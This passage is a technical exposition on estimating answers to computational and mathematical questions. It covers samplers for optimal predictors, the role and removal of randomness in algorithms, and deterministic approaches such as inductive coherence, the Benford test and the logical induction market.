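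*Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) finds a similar limit for programs that generate test inputs for software. An efficient generator can produce exactly the inputs that satisfy a condition only if the condition is in NP. The paper also describes a condition that is easy to check but unlikely to have an efficient generator, so questions that can be answered quickly may still be hard to generate.

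These results don't show that a particular distributional problem lacks a sampler in Kosoy and Appel's sense, because those samplers may leave out rare questions. *Roughly Polynomial Time* (2016) reports a theorem by Watanabe that is closer to the average case. It concerns generators for NP search problems that come with a distribution over questions. A generator must produce each solvable question, with a certificate, as often as the distribution does, up to a polynomial factor. If every such problem had an efficient generator, randomised and nondeterministic algorithms would solve the same problems in exponential time, which researchers consider unlikely.

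*Roughly Polynomial Time* gives a method for generating random yes-or-no questions whose answers are known in advance. The method works for a wide range of hard problems, but it may not generate every question of a given length. An estimator that learned from these questions would be optimal for the questions the method generates, which may not be the ones people need answered.

Advice can make up for a missing sampler, but only if somebody else has already solved the cases. Kosoy and Appel show that practically any problem becomes samplable if the advice can be random and is long enough to hold a question and its answer.

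A biased sampler is harder to notice than a missing one because the bias doesn't show in the scores. If the recorded answers are 0.1 too high on average for every question, the search favours programs whose estimates are also 0.1 too high, which adds 0.01 to the squared error. Drawing more cases makes the estimator reproduce the bias more reliably.

The questions can also be unrepresentative, for example if a sampler uses early digits of π instead of the remote ones that people ask about. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring both kinds of sampler error to become negligible as the budget grows and to stay negligible at all larger budgets.

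### Predicting the next bit of a sequence

Kosoy also applied this method to Solomonoff induction, a very general method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence from all the programs that could have produced the bits so far, giving shorter programs more weight. No algorithm can carry it out exactly, because none can identify all the programs that run forever.

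Kosoy's bounded version limits the running time of these programs and defines the problem so that it has a sampler. To estimate the probability that a 1 comes next after k bits, the sampler produces a case like this:

1. Draw a whole number n at random from a distribution that makes very large values fairly common.
2. Flip n coins to choose a program and n more to supply its random bits, and run it for n steps.
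3. If the output is longer than k bits, use the first k as the question. The answer is 1 if the next bit is 1, and 0 otherwise.

If the output has exactly k bits, those bits are still the question and the answer is 0. If the output is shorter, the question is blank and the answer is also 0. The coin flips produce Solomonoff's weighting because a random string begins with a given m-bit program with probability 2^(−m), so shorter programs come up more often.

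The same k bits may be followed by a 1 in one case and a 0 in another, so the recorded answers are right only on average. The search needs only to find a short program that predicts well across the sequences that come up, which it can then run on the observed sequence. Waiting for exact matches to the observed sequence and counting how often a 1 follows would be hopeless, because a particular sequence of 1,000 bits might never come up.

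The distribution in the first step gives n a probability of

log log(k + 3) / log log(m + 3)

of being at least m, or 1 where the formula exceeds 1. Suppose a machine needs 2^((log k)^c) steps to produce k bits. The log-log of that number is c × log log k, so n is large enough for the machine with probability about 1/c, however long the sequence is. Every machine that runs in quasi-polynomial time therefore keeps a roughly constant share of the cases.

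Kosoy expected the resulting estimator to predict the output of any such machine, including machines that flip coins, about as well as an efficient algorithm can. Kosoy called this claim "likely to be a theorem" but had not worked out the details of a proof.

The sampler converges extremely slowly. At budget j it can't run programs for arbitrarily long, so it leaves out all values of n above j (or above k, if k is larger). For a sequence of 1,000 bits, this removes 77% of the distribution at a budget of a million steps, and still removes a third at a budget of 2^1000 steps. The omitted share falls like 1/log log j. This is fast enough for the condition in Kosoy's posts but too slow for the stricter one that Kosoy and Appel later adopted, so their theorem doesn't cover this sampler as it stands.

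## What random bits add and when they can be removed

Whether random bits help an estimator, and whether anything else could replace them, depends on where the computation uses them. The method that searches through cases it generates itself needs random bits, but the one whose advice specifies the best program has the same guarantee without them.

### Noise in the reported number

Take a question with true answer f and an estimator whose output P varies from run to run. The error P − f is the sum of P − E[P], the output's distance from its own average, and E[P] − f, the error of that average. Squaring the sum and averaging over the coin flips removes the cross term, because P − E[P] averages to 0. This leaves

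E[(P − f)²] = (E[P] − f)² + Var(P).

The variance Var(P) is the average of (P − E[P])², so it can't be negative. Coin flips that change the reported number can therefore only add to the expected squared error. An estimator that always returned E[P] would have an expected squared error lower by exactly Var(P).

About 24% of numbers like the one on the plate are prime. Estimating 0.24 every time gives an average squared error of 0.18. Another estimator ignores the number and answers "yes" (1) with probability 24% and "no" (0) otherwise. Its mean estimate is also 0.24, but its variance adds 0.18 to the error, for a total of 0.36.

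Averaging N runs with new coin flips reduces this kind of noise, because the variance falls from Var(P) to Var(P)/N. For the yes-or-no estimator, averaging ten runs reduces the error to 0.20, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.184. Averaging also works for the search through short programs. On unpredictable answers, with a budget of 1,024 steps, the search tended to pick a program that had done well by chance and answers 1/3 or 2/3, and its error was 0.28. Such programs split about evenly on any new question, so over many runs the estimates average close to 1/2. Nearly all of the excess over 0.25 is therefore variance, and repeating the whole search a few times and averaging the estimates would remove most of it.

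An optimal estimator P may use many random bits, but its outputs on a given input must usually be close together. Kosoy and Appel allow an algorithm to double its running time and its supply of random bits, so P can be compared with an algorithm that runs it twice and averages the outputs. Averaging two independent runs lowers the mean squared error by half the variance of P's output. If no allowed algorithm can beat P by more than ε, the average variance of P is at most 2ε. With ε at one in a million, the typical spread between an output and its mean is at most about 0.0014.

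### A fixed string that does as well

An estimator can also use random bits to choose what to compute before it reports a credence. Suppose it has time for one division, picks the divisor at random from 2, 3 and 5, and then reports the best credence that the number is prime given the result. Over all whole numbers near 7.6 million, its average squared error is 0.0551 when it divides by 2, 0.0571 by 3 and 0.0581 by 5. Choosing at random gives the average of the three, 0.0568, so it would do better to divide by 2 every time.

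The same reasoning applies to any randomised algorithm once the distribution of questions is fixed. For each string r of random bits, let e(r) be the average error over the questions if the algorithm uses r every time. The randomised algorithm's error is the average of e(r) over all strings, and at least one string has an error no greater than that average. Using that string every time therefore does at least as well as using random ones. The argument also works if e(r) measures running time or money.

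In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) gives the corresponding argument in decision theory. If you have a credence for each possible state of the world, you can work out the expected value of each action. Flipping a coin between two actions has an expected value between theirs, so it can't beat the better one and matches it only when the two are tied. Icard states that this argument assumes your choice doesn't cause the state of the world. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors against somebody who learns your strategy before moving, and there playing at random is plainly better.

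The best string depends on the distribution. If the even numbers are removed, dividing by 2 reveals nothing and the error is 0.110, compared with 0.106 for a random divisor. Both figures assume that the estimator adjusts its credences to the new class. Always dividing by 3 would lower the error to 0.102, but only someone who knew about the removal would have a reason to choose it.

### Trading random bits for advice

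Kosoy and Appel use the averaging argument to compare two of the resources they track, random bits and advice. Suppose algorithms may use r random bits and a bits of advice at a given size, where both limits are orders of growth, so that doubling them makes no difference. Their first result is that an estimator which is optimal under these limits also matches rivals that use r + a random bits. The proof modifies the rival:

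1. For each size, find the setting of the rival's first a random bits that gives the least average error, with the other r bits still random.
2. Put that setting into the rival's advice.
3. The modified rival is within the original limits, so the estimator matches it. The modified rival does at least as well as the original one, so the estimator matches that too.

The second result applies the same change to the estimator. If an optimal estimator exists with r + a random bits, then one exists with only r.

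The exchange explains why circuits can do without random bits, while the search through short programs can't simply move its coin flips into logarithmic advice. In the example with products of two 301-digit primes, solving a single case uses at least 2,000 random bits. However, the advice doesn't have to store the coin flips if it can name the program that the search uses them to find.

The exchange works in only one direction, because no number of coin flips can replace the bit of advice that told whether the k-th program halts. Kosoy and Appel require that an efficient algorithm, given the advice, can compute how many random bits the estimator uses at each size. Without this rule, an algorithm could be defined to receive an odd number of coin flips at exactly those sizes k where the k-th program halts, and it could then solve this uncomputable problem by counting its flips.

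The theory leaves out the work of finding the best setting, just as it leaves out the work of choosing the best program, and for some problems nobody can find the best setting.

### One string for every question

A string that does well on average may fail badly on some questions. Leonard Adleman proved in 1978 that for many randomised algorithms a single string works for every question of a given length, and Charles Bennett and John Gill later extended the result to algorithms that can wrongly answer either yes or no.

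Primality testing shows why. Suppose the Miller–Rabin test uses the same string of coin flips to choose twelve bases for each of the nine million seven-digit numbers. A composite passes all twelve rounds with probability at most 1/4^12, about one in 16.8 million, so the expected number of composites that pass is at most 0.54. Every string that fails lets at least one composite through, so at most 54% of strings can fail. The remaining strings, at least 46%, give the right answer on all nine million numbers. With 22 rounds, all but about one string in two million would work.

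For numbers this small, a much shorter list of bases is enough. Carl Pomerance, John Selfridge and Samuel Wagstaff reported in 1980 that the smallest composite to pass the test with bases 2, 3 and 5 is 25,326,001. Testing with those three bases therefore shows whether any seven-digit plate is prime, without any coin flips.

The same calculation for hundred-digit numbers shows that some string encoding 167 bases gives the correct answer for every number. With ten more bases, practically any string works. But confirming by direct checking that a particular string works would mean testing nearly 10^100 numbers. In *Can noise have power?*, an online discussion from 2014, one commenter makes the general point that the theorem shows only that good strings exist, and that nobody knows an efficient way to find one from the input length. Adleman's theorem therefore replaces random bits with advice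 and leaves open whether an algorithm can work without either.

### Hard problems as a source of coin flips

Derandomisation means replacing a randomised algorithm with a deterministic one that isn't much slower, usually by at most a polynomial factor. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some deterministic polynomial-time algorithm solves. BPP is the class that some randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The question of whether P = BPP is the question of whether every problem in BPP can be derandomised.

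Removing the random bits from an algorithm can be reduced to estimating an average. For a fixed input, a randomised algorithm is a circuit that takes only the random bits. The circuit outputs 1 on at least 2/3 of the possible settings of those bits if the right answer is "yes", and on at most 1/3 if it is "no". Monte Carlo sampling estimates this fraction to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, from 185 runs. A deterministic polynomial-time method that estimated it to within 0.1 for every circuit would prove that P = BPP.

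Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson showed in the late 1980s how to build such a method from a hard problem. Their generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long one. Each output bit is the answer to the hard problem on a different selection of the seed's bits, and any two selections share only a few positions. If an efficient algorithm behaved noticeably differently on the generator's output than on true coin flips, one could use it to predict some output bit from the earlier ones. Because the selections overlap so little, this predictor could be turned into a small circuit that guesses answers to the hard problem better than chance, which is impossible by assumption.

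A generator's seeds can be short enough to try all of them. An algorithm that uses 1,000 random bits has 2^1000 possible random strings, far too many to try. If a generator can produce adequate substitutes from 20-bit seeds, about a million runs cover every seed, and their average is close to the average over true coin flips. The new algorithm is deterministic but a million times slower, so a slowdown described as small can still be large in practice.

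Nisan and Wigderson needed a problem on which small circuits can hardly do better than guessing, so that always estimating 1/2 is very nearly the best a small circuit can do. Like the hard-core bits, the answers to such a problem are completely determined but still work as coin flips for anyone with limited computing power. Logical uncertainty is therefore a possible substitute for randomness, as well as something people use randomness to estimate.

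Russell Impagliazzo and Wigderson weakened the requirement in 1997 by proving that P = BPP if some problem solvable in exponential time needs circuits of exponential size. Each smaller circuit only has to get at least one input wrong at every large input length, and their construction turns the problem into one that is hard almost everywhere. Most complexity theorists expect such problems to exist, but proving that a specific problem needs large circuits is notoriously difficult. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, wrote in a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* that a proof of P = BPP without assumptions did not seem close.

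If the condition holds, predictor schemes don't need random bits either. A scheme can run on every seed of a generator and report the average, which is close to E[P] and avoids the variance of a single random run. A generator with short seeds can bring the approximation error down to 1/j at budget j with only a polynomial increase in running time. An error of that size counts as negligible for the schemes, but not under the basic definition of an optimal estimator.

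### Two problems that started with coins

Polynomial identity testing is the problem of deciding whether two algebraic expressions are always equal. It is the standard example of a problem with a fast randomised algorithm but no known fast deterministic one. For instance, the 20-by-20 Vandermonde determinant equals a product of 190 differences between its variables, but expanding the determinant to check this would produce about 2 × 10^18 terms.

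The random test chooses a random number for each variable and compares the two sides. If the expressions differ, their difference is a polynomial that is not identically 0. A result usually named after Jacob Schwartz and Richard Zippel shows that if this polynomial has degree d and each variable takes a random value from a set of S numbers, it equals 0 with probability at most d/S. For the determinant, d is 190. With integers from 1 to 19,000, two different expressions agree with probability at most 1%, and three independent trials reduce that bound to one in a million. Each trial takes a few thousand arithmetic operations.

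As with primality, a fixed list of test values exists that would distinguish every unequal pair of a given size, but it is hard to find. Valentine Kabanets and Impagliazzo proved in the early 2000s that a fast deterministic algorithm for the general problem would imply new lower bounds on circuit size. Derandomising even this one problem therefore requires progress on the kind of question that makes P = BPP hard to prove. Researchers have succeeded in restricted cases. In 2021, Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved lower bounds that give a deterministic test for expressions with a fixed number of layers of operations. The test takes more than polynomial but less than exponential time.

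Primality was in the same position until 2002, when Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a deterministic polynomial-time test that depends on no unproved assumption. Later versions take a number of steps that grows roughly as the sixth power of the number of binary digits. For a hundred-digit number, that is about 10^15 steps, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 4 × 10^7 for one round of Miller–Rabin. People who need large primes have continued to use randomised tests.

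### The claim that more thought can replace randomness

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, an influential advocate of Bayesian statistics, as saying that for every randomised method there is a nonrandomised one that "delivers better performance but requires more thought".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, defends this view in *Worse Than Random* (2008) with the example of a combination lock. The lock has four positions with 20 numbers each, which gives 160,000 combinations. Entering 0-0-0-0 over and over will almost certainly never open it, and entering random combinations is a great improvement. But a random search can repeat combinations, so it takes 160,000 tries on average and has a 37% chance of failing after that many. Trying the combinations in order takes about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000.

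In Yudkowsky's view, the coin flips contributed nothing. The first method is bad and the systematic one good because we know that a combination that has failed once will fail again. He argues that if you know enough to see that a deterministic method is unusually poor, you should be able to use that knowledge to design a deterministic method that beats the random one. For example, on a dial lock that tolerates an error of two in each number, going up in ones wastes most of the tries, and a random search usually does better. Going up in fives does better still, because each try covers 125 three-number combinations.

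He allows exceptions for opponents who can predict your choices and for cases where using the knowledge takes more effort than it is worth. These exceptions cover most of the reasons computer scientists give for using randomness, so the dispute is largely about how much of his claim remains.

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* addresses a theorem that seems to contradict its argument. A forecaster hears yes-or-no predictions from n experts and halves an expert's weight each time that expert is wrong. If the forecaster follows the weighted majority and the best expert makes m mistakes, the forecaster makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n). If the forecaster instead says "yes" with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind "yes", the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. With 16 experts, the best of whom errs ten times, the limit is about 34 mistakes for the first method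 and about 19 expected mistakes for the second.

Yudkowsky attributes the gap to what each proof allows the environment to do. The first covers an environment that arranges for slightly more than half of the weight to be wrong whenever the forecaster errs. This plan fails about half the time against the second forecaster, because the environment can't see the random bits. If it received a copy of them in advance, the second forecaster's tighter limit on errors would no longer hold. He predicts that the majority rule will do better on ordinary problems. If three quarters of the weight is behind "yes" and that share is a well-calibrated probability, following the majority is wrong 25% of the time and randomising is wrong 37.5% of the time. A commenter who simulated independent experts found that the randomised version made more errors on average, and that both versions made far fewer errors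 than their limits allow.

An estimator can avoid random bits by reporting the share of the weight directly, since the randomised forecaster needs a coin only to turn that share into a "yes" or a "no". The forecaster's chance of a mistake is exactly the distance between the share and the true answer. An estimator that states the share and is penalised by that distance therefore gets the lower limit without flipping any coins, and has nothing to hide from the environment. Questions whose answers react to the forecast raise other difficulties.

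### When someone chooses the question to defeat the algorithm

Aaronson agreed in his comments that randomness never helps when the distribution of questions is fixed, citing the averaging argument. He disagreed about the case where the distribution isn't fixed, and proposed a puzzle about a string of n bits, exactly n/4 of which are 1s. The 1s are all in the left half or all in the right half, and you have to find out which by looking at as few bits as possible.

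Each randomly chosen position has a one-in-four chance of holding a 1, and a single 1 settles the question with certainty. Finding one takes about four looks on average, however long the string is. Anyone who checks positions in a fixed order can be given a string that shows them only 0s until they have checked more than n/4 positions in one half.

The two sides disagreed partly because they meant different things by "worst case". In *Can noise have power?*, a commenter distinguishes three situations: the input may be chosen without regard to your method, with knowledge of the method but not the coin flips, or with knowledge of both. For a string of 1,000 bits, the results of the puzzle are as follows.

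| Who arranges the 1s | Fixed order, alternating between halves | Random positions without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: they are placed at random | 3.5 looks on average | 4 looks on average |
| An opponent who knows the method but not the coins | 501 looks | 4 looks on average |
| An opponent who knows the method and the coins | 501 looks | at least 251 looks |

The first row supports Yudkowsky, because a fixed alternating order beats random positions by using the knowledge that one half contains no 1s. For the second row, he wanted people to replace "worst case", which sounds like ordinary bad luck, with a description of an adversarial superintelligence that can read everything except the random bits. Aaronson replied that computer scientists plan for such an adversary without believing in it, because they don't know which questions the environment will supply and want a method that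 works on all of them.

The puzzle also suggests why P = BPP is hard to prove. If the string has 2^k bits and sits in a sealed box that reveals one bit at a time, checking bits at random is exponentially better than checking them in any fixed order. Aaronson notes that complexity theorists use this construction to build imaginary settings in which randomness helps. A proof that P = BPP would have to use a property of ordinary programs that sealed boxes lack, such as having code that one can read.

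An estimator scored on average over a fixed distribution belongs in the first row, but its user's situation may not, as in the case of the 29-digit composite that passes the primality test for a fixed set of bases. Flipping new coins after the question arrives protects against an opponent who has read the list of bases, and it takes almost no extra work.

### What the thought would cost

Yudkowsky answered that once you know your probability distribution, you should work with it rather than plan for the worst case. Aaronson called that "an enormous 'once'", because a programmer usually has only a vague idea of what a program's inputs will be.

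The sorting algorithm quicksort illustrates the problem. It picks one item from a list, divides the others into smaller and larger ones, and repeats this on each part. If it always picks the first item, a list of a million items in random order takes about 28 million comparisons, while a list that is already in order takes 500 billion. Lists that are already in order are common, so the slow case can arise even without an adversary. Picking items at random brings the average down to about 28 million on every list. A programmer who knew exactly which lists would turn up could do better, but finding out might take weeks, far more work than writing the one line of code that picks at random.

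Commenters in both discussions turned this into a general argument. Suppose you hold the credences of Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to inputs with shorter descriptions. The worst input of a given length for your program has a short description, namely "the worst input of this length for this program". If the program has m bits, that input gets a weight of roughly 2^(−m) divided by the length. For a fixed program, this weight shrinks only in inverse proportion to the input's length, so if the worst case takes exponential time, the average does too, and a Bayesian with this prior can't ignore the worst case. At practical sizes the argument is weak, because 2^(−m) for a program of 1,000 bits is about 10^(−301). It also loses its force if the prior gives less weight to inputs that take a long time to generate, since finding the worst input may be slow.

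By the end of their exchange, Yudkowsky and Aaronson differed mainly in emphasis. Both said they liked to derandomise algorithms. Aaronson stressed that this is hard work and sometimes impossible, and Yudkowsky answered that he had never denied that it takes work. Another commenter, who specialises in numerical optimisation, reported seeing plenty of evidence for Jaynes's view in that field, and added that people use random methods because the alternative takes thought.

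Jaynes is right if he meant only that, for a known distribution, some deterministic method always does at least as well, which the averaging argument proves. If he meant that people can find that method with a reasonable amount of work, the hundred-digit primes count against him, because nearly every string of coin flips would work but certifying any one of them would take too much computation. If the method must run in polynomial time and be right on every question, his claim is close to P = BPP, which most experts believe but philosophical argument can't establish.

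Icard reaches a similar position through decision theory and defends two reasons for randomising. The first is that a person who is unsure what to do should take the best option they know of, which may be a randomised one. This reason covers quicksort and most uses of Monte Carlo sampling, but it applies only until someone thinks of a better option.

His second reason is limited memory, and it applies even to someone who can work out the best plan without effort. If you can't remember earlier attempts at Yudkowsky's lock, a deterministic rule enters the same combination every time, so it either opens the lock at once or never does. Entering random combinations eventually opens it with probability 1. By the averaging argument, some fixed sequence of combinations still does at least as well, but following it means keeping track of your place, which takes 18 bits of memory for this lock, while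 choosing combinations by coin flips takes none.

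## Deterministic forecasts of mathematical statements

Optimal predictor schemes are designed for a specified class of questions, and they often need random bits to find a good method. The main alternative approach is deterministic and aims to assign a probability to every sentence that a formal theory can express. A formal theory has a language, a list of axioms and rules of proof. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, can express "7614829 is prime", "this program outputs 0 on input 12" and "there are no odd perfect numbers".

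### Coherent distributions

One can start by requiring a probability distribution over sentences to be coherent. This means that every theorem has probability 1 and that, whenever the theory proves two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Gaifman showed in 1964 that every coherent distribution is a weighted mixture of the consistent ways of declaring every sentence true or false.

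Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues explain in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that a coherent distribution can't represent uncertainty about the output of a computation that halts, even if nobody has run it. The step-by-step record of such a computation proves its output, so every true statement about that output is a theorem, and a coherent distribution gives every theorem probability 1. This is the problem of logical omniscience again. A coherent distribution describes the beliefs of somebody who has had forever to think, and no algorithm can compute it. It allows uncertainty only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

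In 2012, Abram Demski proposed approximating a coherent distribution instead. His algorithm revises the probability of each sentence in rounds, and the limits of these probabilities form a coherent distribution. But coherence in the limit doesn't constrain the probabilities in any particular round. An approximation could give "7614829 is prime" a probability of 99% until it found the factor 271, and 0 from then on. It would be coherent in the limit, but its forecast would become sensible only after the question was settled. Requiring round n to give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of at most n characters doesn't solve this problem, because a theorem's probability can still be anything until n reaches the length of its shortest proof.

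Inductive coherence closes part of the gap with a condition on patterns. Suppose an efficient program can write out three lists of sentences, and the theory proves for each n that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true. The sum of the probabilities assigned to these three sentences in round n must then approach 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are far too long to find by round n. Two smaller conditions require the probability of a contradiction to approach 0 and the probabilities to converge along any efficiently written list in which each sentence implies the next. Together, the three conditions ensure that if an efficient program writes out only theorems, the probability assigned to its nth sentence in round n approaches 1.

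Garrabrant and colleagues define their algorithm for forecasting mathematical statements in terms of coin flips, but it runs deterministically. The definition describes a process that draws random programs one after another, reads each program's output as a list of claims, and accepts the list if it is consistent with everything accepted so far. The probability of a sentence is the chance that this process accepts it. In round n, the algorithm computes this chance exactly for 2^n random strings of 2^n bits each. In round 4, that means 256 coin flips with about 10^77 possible outcomes. Monte Carlo sampling could estimate the same chance from a few thousand runs, though every run would still need a long search for inconsistencies.

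Inductive coherence doesn't ensure sensible probabilities for single cases. The probabilities that a remote digit of π is 0, 1, 2 and so on must add up to 1, but they do so whether each digit gets 10% or one digit gets 91% and the others get 1% each. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reason to expect their conditions to produce 10% for each digit.

### The Benford test

The Benford test supplies the missing requirement, which is about frequencies. The test is to quickly assign a probability to the statement that the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a 1. The notation is defined by 3 ↑¹ k = 3^k, 3 ↑ⁿ 1 = 3 and 3 ↑ⁿ k = 3 ↑ⁿ⁻¹ (3 ↑ⁿ (k − 1)). Then 3 ↑¹ 3 is 27, and 3 ↑² 3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3 ↑³ 3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion 3s, and probably no one will ever know its first digit.

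The numbers 3 ↑ⁿ 3 are all powers of 3. The first digit of 3^m depends only on the fractional part of m × log₁₀ 3, and it is 1 when that part is less than log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30103. As m runs through the whole numbers, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of powers of 3 start with a 1. This is an instance of Benford's law, which gives the frequency of d as a first digit as log₁₀(1 + 1/d). Nobody has shown that the much sparser sequence 3 ↑ⁿ 3 has the same frequencies, but without a way to compute the digits, 30.1% is the only reasonable answer. An algorithm passes the test if its probabilities converge to log₁₀ 2 as n grows and it runs within a time limit.

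A programmer could pass by typing in 0.30103. In their paper on the test, Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a general version, which covers every simple sequence of sentences whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin. They call such a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p. Each sentence in it must be provable or refutable, and a program must be able to recognise the members of the sequence within a time limit T. The condition that makes it look random concerns every other program W that selects some of the members. If W is k bits long, and r is the fraction of true sentences among the first m that it selects, then

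|r − p| < c × k × √(log log m) / √m,

for some constant c that is the same for all W and all m from 3 upwards. The right-hand side shrinks at the rate that the law of the iterated logarithm gives for real coin flips. The factor k allows for luck, because there are more long programs than short ones and some of them will select unusual runs by chance. If real flips of a coin with bias p decided the truth values, the sequence would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. That the leading digits of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 form one is a conjecture.

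To give a probability to the Nth sentence on a fixed list of all sentences, the algorithm in the paper works as follows:

1. List the programs of at most log N bits that accept the number N within the time limit. Each one defines a class of sentences to which sentence N belongs.
2. For every pair of classes X and Y, go through the sentences that are in both, in order, and try to prove or refute each within the time limit. Stop at the first failure. Let Q be the number of sentences settled and F the fraction of them that are true.
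3. For each candidate probability P from 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, give the pair a penalty. This is the length of X in bits or |F − P|√Q / (length of Y × √(log log Q)), whichever is larger.
4. For each P and each Y, find the X with the smallest penalty. The score of P is the largest of these penalties over all Y. Return the P with the lowest score.

The search addresses the reference-class problem that the bettor faced with the number plate. X is a proposed reference class, which is penalised more the longer its description is. Y is an objection to X, which narrows the class to sentences that are true more or less often than P. A good P has a simple class to support it against every objection.

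Suppose that sentence N belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, and that Z is the program that recognises the pattern. If P is close to p, choosing X = Z keeps the penalty below a constant C for every Y, because no program can select members of the pattern whose frequency of true sentences is very different from p. If P is wrong by at least ε, choosing Y = Z makes the penalty exceed C for every X once N is large. Any class X longer than C bits has a penalty above C because of its length. There are only finitely many shorter classes, and the number of settled cases Q keeps growing for each of them, so the second penalty eventually exceeds C as well. The algorithm's answer therefore converges to p as N grows.

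For a pattern that takes 100 bits to recognise, with c equal to 1, the proof guarantees an answer within 0.05 of p only after more than 100 billion solved cases. For the leading digits of 3 ↑ⁿ 3, only two cases have been solved, the 2 of 27 and the 7 of 7,625,597,484,987. The four nested loops also multiply the time limit by roughly N⁴.

Kosoy proved that optimal predictor schemes pass a similar test. Here the pattern is a class of questions with a distribution, and the share of "yes" answers must stay close to p among any questions that an efficient algorithm selects. No efficient opponent can then profit by betting against a constant price of p, so the constant is an inexploitable estimator. Any two inexploitable estimators for the same problem have a negligible average squared difference, so an optimal scheme must return numbers close to p on nearly all questions. The hard-core bits are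 such a pattern, with p equal to one half.

The sequence 3 ↑ⁿ 3 doesn't fit this version of the test because it contains only one question for each n. A single bit of advice can hold the answer, so a scheme with logarithmic advice would have to match the estimator that reads that bit. Kosoy's version is informative only when each size has far more questions than the advice can hold answers for.

### Answers that arrive late

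The Benford algorithm and its successors learn about large computations from smaller ones that have already finished. The wait between a forecast and its result therefore grows without limit, which disrupts the usual way of comparing forecasters. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) gives an example in which forecasters predict the first coin toss once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and learn each result only after making all their predictions about it.

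The best forecast is always one half, which gives a total squared error of 278 after four coins and 1,111 predictions. The fourth coin decides 1,000 of those predictions, so a gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has a total error of at most 111 if it fell heads and at least 1,000 if it fell tails. The fifth coin decides nine times as many predictions as the first four together, so that single flip can put the gambler ahead of the better forecaster or behind, and the same is true of every later coin. No forecaster can ensure that its average shortfall goes to 0 against both this gambler and one who always predicts tails. Something similar could happen with real computations, for instance if a large physics simulation contains thousands of copies of one chaotic subsystem.

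Garrabrant and colleagues solve the problem by comparing forecasters only on widely spaced predictions, so that each result is available before the next prediction counts. Their algorithm converges to the best possible forecasts on any subsequence where one of the forecasters it consults already makes them. They describe their bounds on how long this takes as very weak. Kosoy and Appel's estimator avoids the problem when it has a sampler, because it draws new cases independently with coin flips and can score every program on them at once.

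### A market in sentences

Logical induction combines the pattern-finding of inductive coherence with the frequencies of the Benford test. On each day n, the forecaster gives its forecast for every sentence as a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, like the contracts in Kosoy and Appel's betting condition. A slow deductive process publishes theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

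A trader is a program that, on each day n, outputs a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day. An efficient trader must produce this formula in time polynomial in n. The formula must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price never causes a jump in an order. Without this rule, suitable prices might not exist, because prices and orders depend on each other.

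Some shares may never pay out, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every "world" that the published theorems have not ruled out. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, taken over all days and the worlds not ruled out by each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

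Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 100, the trader risks losing about $50 before then. From that day on, each share is worth $1 in every open world and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that will never be settled. Suppose the theory proves that at least one of two sentences is true but proves neither. Ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents cost $5 together. Once the process publishes the theorem, the shares are worth at least $10 in every open world. The market therefore has to price the two sentences consistently with each other, even though shares in them will never pay out.

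The criterion is weaker than the traditional ban on Dutch books. A trader who knows a fact that the market's prices don't reflect may win some money, but no efficient trader can make unlimited profit while risking a bounded amount. Kosoy and Appel also consider an efficient opponent, but they average its profit over questions drawn from a distribution instead of accumulating it over an endless series of days.

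### How to set the prices

The construction begins with a single trader. A routine called the market maker reads the trader's strategy for the day before setting prices. Suppose each price rose by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or fell by the number it would sell, but always stayed between $0 and $1. Because the strategy is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices would stay the same. At those prices the trader buys only at $1, sells only at $0 and otherwise doesn't trade, so it can't make a profit in any world. For example, a trader that buys 0.6 − q shares at a price of q stops trading at 60 cents.

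The fixed point may not be a list of fractions that a computer can write down. The market maker therefore searches through lists of fractions until it finds one that lets the trader gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever world is real. Over all days, these gains total less than $1.

The rest of the construction turns all efficient traders into one:

1. List every efficient trader, by pairing each program with each polynomial time limit and stopping the program when its time is up.
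2. For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy with a budget of b dollars. The copy scales down its trades so that it can never lose more than b in any open world.
3. Let the copy of the kth trader with budget b start on day k, and multiply all its trades by 2^(−k−b). Add the trades of all the copies together.

The copies together can lose at most $2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, a copy with a large enough budget could too. Its share of the combined trades is tiny but fixed, so its profits would eventually exceed the $2 maximum loss and the combined trader would gain without limit. The market maker sets prices that keep the combined trader's gains below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

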